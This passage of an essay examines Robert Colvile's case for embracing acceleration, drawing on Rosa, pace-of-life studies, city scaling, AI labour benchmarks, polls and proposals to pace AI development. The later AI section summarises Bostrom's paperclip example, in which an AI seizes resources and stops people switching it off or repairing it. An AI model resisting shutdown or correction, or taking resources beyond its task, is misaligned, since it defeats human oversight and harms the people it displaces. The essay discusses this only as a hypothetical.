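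Part of his answer is that people produce, communicate and travel more as well as faster. An office worker who wrote ten letters a day at ten minutes each spent 100 minutes on them. If email cuts the time to four minutes a message but she now writes fifty a day, she spends 200 minutes. Her correspondents also have to read and answer the extra forty.

The other part is the need to keep up. Carrigan's *On Social Acceleration* summarises a lecture in which Rosa compared modern life to standing on several downward escalators. Software, qualifications, prices and friendships all keep changing, and a person who stands still on any of them is carried down. People run to stay where they are, feel short of time and look for faster tools, which then speed up the changes that everyone else has to keep up with. Rosa says this can defeat its own purpose, as in London, where average traffic speeds have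 fallen for decades while each driver tries to go faster. He also describes people who catch the last possible train to an event to avoid waiting. This leaves no slack in the journey, so one delay loses them more time than they saved.

Rosa accepts that people partly choose to live faster, because life is too short for everything the world offers and they hope to fit more of it in. This is close to Colvile's view that people like novelty and want more of it. Unlike Colvile, Rosa thinks the hope cannot succeed, because the number of things to do grows along with the speed of doing them. Colvile also advises breathing quietly for fifteen minutes a day. Rosa would be unimpressed, because he notes that many people slow down only so that they can keep up the pace afterwards.

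The theory is hard to test, and some of it could describe almost any period of rapid change. But unlike the argument from choice, it explains why people keep complaining about hurry while buying things that save time.

### Does it do them good?

Colvile linked speed to better health in IBTimes UK without naming a study. The 1999 survey he uses to show how pace varies also has mixed figures on health and happiness.

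Levine and Norenzayan's survey gives Colvile some support on happiness but is evidence against him on heart disease. People in countries with a faster pace of life tended to say they were happier or more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.59 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship), though this was based on only fifteen countries. Faster countries also tended to have higher GDP per head (0.74), more deaths from coronary heart disease (0.35) and more smoking (0.52).

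None of this shows that speed causes anything. Wealth can raise the pace of life as well as result from it, because high wages and rents push people to use their time carefully. Levine and Norenzayan think both happen. Ambitious people may also move to fast cities, so a city's pace may partly reflect who chose to live there. If wealth makes people both hurried and content, fast countries will be happier than slow ones even if the hurry itself doesn't help, or does some harm.

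Levine and Norenzayan tried to separate wealth from pace by holding pace constant and testing whether wealth still went with wellbeing. This does not show whether pace still goes with wellbeing when wealth is held constant. The remaining correlation, 0.35, was not statistically significant, and they concluded that wealth could not account for the link between pace and wellbeing. But they had complete data for only about thirteen countries, and a real correlation of that size would usually not reach significance in so small a sample. They admitted that missing data made the test far from ideal.

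The figures that Levine and Norenzayan printed for each country make it possible to check whether pace goes with wellbeing when wealth is held constant. Across the fifteen countries, the correlation between the two is 0.59, but it falls to about 0.22 after adjusting for GDP per head. The unadjusted correlation also depends heavily on Mexico, which was by far the slowest and least happy of the fifteen. Without Mexico, it falls to about 0.29. Japan was fast and rather discontented, while Canada was middling in pace and among the happiest. With so few countries these estimates are imprecise, but they leave very little evidence that speed itself makes people happier.

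The evidence that speed harms health is open to similar doubts. Richer countries have older populations, and older people die of heart disease more often, but the paper mentions no adjustment for age. Wealth also seemed to explain the link with smoking. However, Levine had earlier compared 36 American cities, where wealth differs less than it does between countries, and found a stronger correlation of 0.51 between pace and deaths from heart disease. Rich countries do have longer life expectancy, which may be what Colvile had in mind, but he would then have to show that speed accounts for some of the gain usually attributed to medicine, food and clean water.

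National averages also don't show who benefits. Magowan notes that a single mother in Britain has about twenty fewer hours a week at her own disposal than a woman in a couple with two incomes and no children. Next-day delivery may save both of them a trip to the shops, but a faster pace of work hurts the single mother more because she has less spare time. Colvile recognises the danger, and Kirkus Reviews quotes his closing hope that good leaders will ensure that "techno-Utopia for the few does not become dystopia for the many".

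### Cities and innovation

Colvile's claim about innovation draws on research into city size. Physicists and economists use the formula Y = Y₀N^β to describe how a city's total income or number of patents (Y) grows with its population (N). Y₀ is a constant, and β measures how fast the total rises. When β is above 1, a city twice as large has more than twice the total. *Urban regulatory focus*, a paper on city size and behaviour, reports that β is above 1 for income, bank deposits, new patents and walking speed, but also for crime and disease. The usual explanation is that people in big cities meet more often, which spreads both ideas and infections.

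Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, tested that explanation with Swedish population records. Total wages rose faster than population (β = 1.082), so doubling a city's size raised wages per head by about 6%. House moves and divorces, which they took as signs of a faster pace of life, also rose faster than population. They then asked how much of the wage effect came from living in a big city and how much from the kind of people who live there.

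They used the records of 1.29 million employed men. When they compared men with similar education, experience, test scores and types of job, about 34% of the wage effect remained. When they tracked the pay of men who moved to larger places, the figure was 61%. They concluded that contact between people explains roughly half of the effect. The rest comes from talented people moving to big cities, which adds nothing to the country's total talent and leaves smaller towns with less. Men with the least education gained 17% in pay over the ten years after moving to one of the four largest cities, about half of what the average mover to Stockholm gained.

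This partly supports Colvile. Dense, busy places do seem to make people more productive, though by less than the raw figures suggest. But comparing large and small cities in one year cannot show what happens when a whole society speeds up. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the physicist Geoffrey West, who helped lead the research on city scaling, argued at a conference that growth of this kind needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals. Eventually society would need one as large as the industrial revolution every year, which West thinks is obviously unsustainable.

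## What the book says about AI, and how AI tests its argument

AI may be the one part of acceleration that frightened Colvile. A Goodreads reviewer called Jeff found him optimistic about fixing almost everything except AI. Jeff called AI Colvile's "one bugaboo" because Colvile worried that machines would replace people entirely.

The reading list that Colvile published with the paperback suggests where the worry came from. In it he recommends *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as "Why AI could kill us all, the thoughtful version", and adds that he "pretty much stole the whole thing". The list also includes two books by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who looks forward to people merging with intelligent machines. Another Goodreads reviewer, Melanie, thought Colvile leaned towards Kurzweil's enthusiasm.

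Bostrom's book is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He argues that such an AI could be brilliant at reaching a goal that isn't sensible. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it buys wire and improves the machinery, as a factory manager would. But more metal, energy and computing power would mean more paperclips, so it has reason to acquire them all. It also has reason to stop people from switching it off, since being switched off would end production. Although it doesn't hate people, it eventually uses up land and materials they need to live.

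Steven Poole, reviewing a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, later explained that the owner in the paperclip example has forgotten to say when to stop. Bostrom thinks even a fixed target might not be enough, because an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, and might go on using resources to check.

Colvile wrote about AI at more length in *Dancing with robots* (2016), a Spectator review of three books on the subject. He expected AI to bring better medical diagnoses and better devices, and described it as "not so much sweeping across our world as seeping into it". He also knew that forecasters had often embarrassed themselves. In 1960 the computing pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within ten years. A researcher in the 1970s admitted that all the dates he had predicted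 fell after his retirement. Colvile thought the latest forecasts might be just as premature, "but perhaps not", and that robots might start to take the lead "surprisingly soon". His view has held up better than Russell's guess, reported by Poole, that real AI was about 80 years away.

The writer Gaylord Dold's Goodreads review quotes a gloomier passage about work, in which Colvile expects educated, technically skilled people in big cities to pull away from those "forced into low-wage jobs and threatened by automation". Colvile writes that the ties between rich and poor will weaken because the winners will believe they earned their rewards entirely by their own efforts. He therefore thinks the "techno-Utopia for the few" that he warns against at the end of the book is quite likely.

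Colvile wrote the book before AI systems could do much professional work, so applying its argument to them extends it further than he did.

### Who keeps the creative work?

By 2017 Colvile was more cheerful about automation. He wrote in his BBC Capital article that the jobs people kept, and the new ones, would involve "applying ingenuity and creativity to problems" or managing what computers do. He expected that software that cut the work on a bank document from three hours to three minutes would leave "the remaining lawyers" with more complex and valuable work.

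How many lawyers remain depends on demand. Suppose a firm has 60 lawyers who each spend half their time on such documents. The software reduces that work from 30 full-time jobs to half of one. Unless clients then want about twice as much complex work, the firm needs only about half its lawyers. Junior lawyers also learn their trade on routine documents, so the firm would need another way to train people for harder cases.

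AI has since moved into the creative work as well. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both the company's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

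An AI agent that fails on most projects can still take a lot of work from people. Suppose a designer charges $600 for a job, and an attempt by an agent costs $50, including an expert's time to check it. A client can try the agent first and hire the designer only if it fails. This costs $635 on average if the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, which is more than hiring the designer directly. If the agent's success rate rises to 41.3%, the average cost falls to about $402, and the designer loses four jobs in ten. At these prices, the agent is worth trying first if it succeeds more than about 8% of the time.

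Colvile did say that some of the remaining jobs would consist of managing computers, and somebody still has to decide what the client needs and judge the result. But judging a design takes much less time than making one, so the same amount of design work would employ fewer people, as in the bank example.

Early reports of AI's effect on jobs are mixed. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, written for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, Powell and Jung (2026) say that companies have blamed AI for significant layoffs and that large parts of coders' work have become automatable. They also say that economists' predictions vary wildly. Firms have an obvious motive to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the index.

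### Do people want AI to develop this fast?

In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In its poll 64% of American adults said so, including majorities of both main parties, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Powell and Jung cite an international survey in which just 16% of people were more excited than concerned about AI. They also report that 34% of people in Britain now count AI among the top risks to humanity. It ranks third, behind climate change and war, up from tenth in 2022.

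Colvile can answer with his argument from choice. He made a political version of it in *A cascade of wishful thinking* (2020), his Spectator review of Danny Dorling's *Slowdown*. Dorling hoped that people would grow wiser and stop buying things they did not need. "Has the man not heard of Gwyneth Paltrow?" Colvile asked. He complained that Dorling saw capitalism as "something done to us, rather than something we do ourselves". By the same reasoning, if someone tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then asks a chatbot to plan dinner, her use of the chatbot shows what she really wants.

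But her use of the chatbot shows only that she wants help with dinner. She can choose whether to use it, but not how soon a company trains a more powerful one. She cannot buy slower AI development, and cancelling her subscription would not delay the next model. There is almost no evidence for Colvile's argument here, because people's purchases do not show how fast they want AI to develop.

Polls have a weakness too, because people can say they want slower development without giving anything up. They might change their minds if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment. A more useful survey would ask how long a delay in treatment they would accept in exchange for slower development. Without such a survey, the AP-NORC result is fairly strong evidence that Americans are uneasy about the pace, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to change it.

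### Can anyone slow it down?

Colvile's American publisher promises that the book will explain why, if acceleration is inevitable, people should "rush to embrace it". Some people building AI now disagree. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting the speed of development without stopping it.

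In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws in November to bring it about. The leading companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

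The wait would matter most if AI made each new model quicker to build. Suppose the next four models would take six months, three months, six weeks and three weeks, a little over eleven months in total. If developers had to wait three months before starting each one, all four would take about 23 months. The first step would take 50% longer, but the last would take about five times as long. The five-second trading pause during the Flash Crash was useful for a similar reason.

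David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that companies were asking for rules that would serve their own interests. The criticism has some merit for the compulsory assessments and testing. If these cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $40 million would spend half. The criticism applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly restrict whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up. Sacks could reply that lawmakers might extend the wait to everyone, so much depends on the details of the law.

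The best argument against slowing down is that some people lose by it. Colvile asked the economist Dambisa Moyo what she thought of the "degrowth" movement, which wants rich economies to stop growing. She told him to visit her parents in Zambia, where even middle-class professionals put up with regular power cuts, and then to see the countryside. Delaying AI can harm people too. If a new model led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, about 25,000 people would die if the treatment were held back for 90 days. Amodei's wait would delay any discoveries made with the next model, but it would not directly delay this treatment, because doctors and scientists could use the new model while its makers waited to build another.

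The campaign for pacing counts against Colvile's belief that people are unlikely to want to slow down, but counts less against his doubt that they can. Amodei's measures are still proposals, and he wants a law because a company that waited alone would fall behind. Colvile would not necessarily object to all of these measures, since he favoured regulation in finance.

Powell and Jung think governments have argued too much about speed and too little about direction. They say Britain and the European Union first concentrated on AI safety and then turned sharply towards growth. Britain proposed AI legislation in 2024, dropped it from the parliamentary session in 2025 and announced a £2 billion plan for computing power soon afterwards. Powell and Jung accept that Europe needs a strong AI industry but call this only part of the solution. IPPR found that 85% of AI applications aimed at general improvements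 to office processes and only 15% at specific problems in particular sectors. In healthcare, developers had concentrated on treatment and administration and neglected prevention, which is less profitable.

Powell and Jung want governments to place AI experts in schools, hospitals and councils, use public contracts to draw companies towards harder problems, and give citizens a financial stake in AI through public funds. Colvile trusts what people buy, but that does little to answer the point about prevention, since patients cannot choose a product that nobody has found it profitable to make. He has grounds to doubt that the state would direct AI well. One of its ministers wrote himself a letter and then refused the request in it, and Powell and Jung themselves mention official AI projects as modest as converting text to British spelling.

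### When change outruns adaptation

Colvile's advice to adapt to acceleration assumes that people have enough time to do so before the next change arrives.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that they may not. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models increases 2.5-fold and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls to a tenth. If those trends continue once AI does as much research as all human scientists together, the combined effort of people and AI will be thirteen times as large a year later. At 4% a year, that growth would take about 65 years.

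Thirteen times the effort would bring less than thirteen times the progress, because experiments take time and researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow trials. They still think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

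They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

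The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and institutions do not. If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, the same history would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of ordinary progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A parliament with a five-year term would face fifty years of new technology between elections. Colvile saw a mild form of this in 2016, when he called it a near-certainty that the gap between "efficient firms and sluggish state" would keep growing.

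Workers face the same problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In April 2026 Powell and Jung put one leading model at nearly 12 hours on software tasks. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held for the ten doublings in a three-year degree, which is a large assumption, a student who enrolled when models could do 27-hour tasks would graduate when models could do tasks that take a person almost fourteen years of full-time work, so it is hard to know what that student should study.

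There is still a good case for adapting. AI reaches daily life only as fast as people and organisations take it up, and Powell and Jung describe its use as patchy, with several sectors using it far less than they could. A hospital that takes five years to change its procedures gives its staff five years to adjust, however fast AI research moves. AI can also help people adapt, by tutoring a worker in a new skill at any hour or helping an official get through a thousand pages of evidence in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help significantly, though they expect human brains and official timetables to go on limiting how fast people make good decisions. They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

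Much of what they recommend is early adaptation. They want governments to remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI, a view close to Colvile's enthusiasm for better software in government. They also suggest building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before the fastest period begins, and preventing any small group from gaining control of the most powerful systems.

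Adapting afterwards works when people can recover from their mistakes. A designer who loses four jobs in ten can look for other work, and a government can compensate her or pay for her training. The agile method that Colvile favours for public software also relies on people being able to fix faults. An AI like the one in Bostrom's example would stop people from repairing it, so they would have to find the fault before they switched it on.
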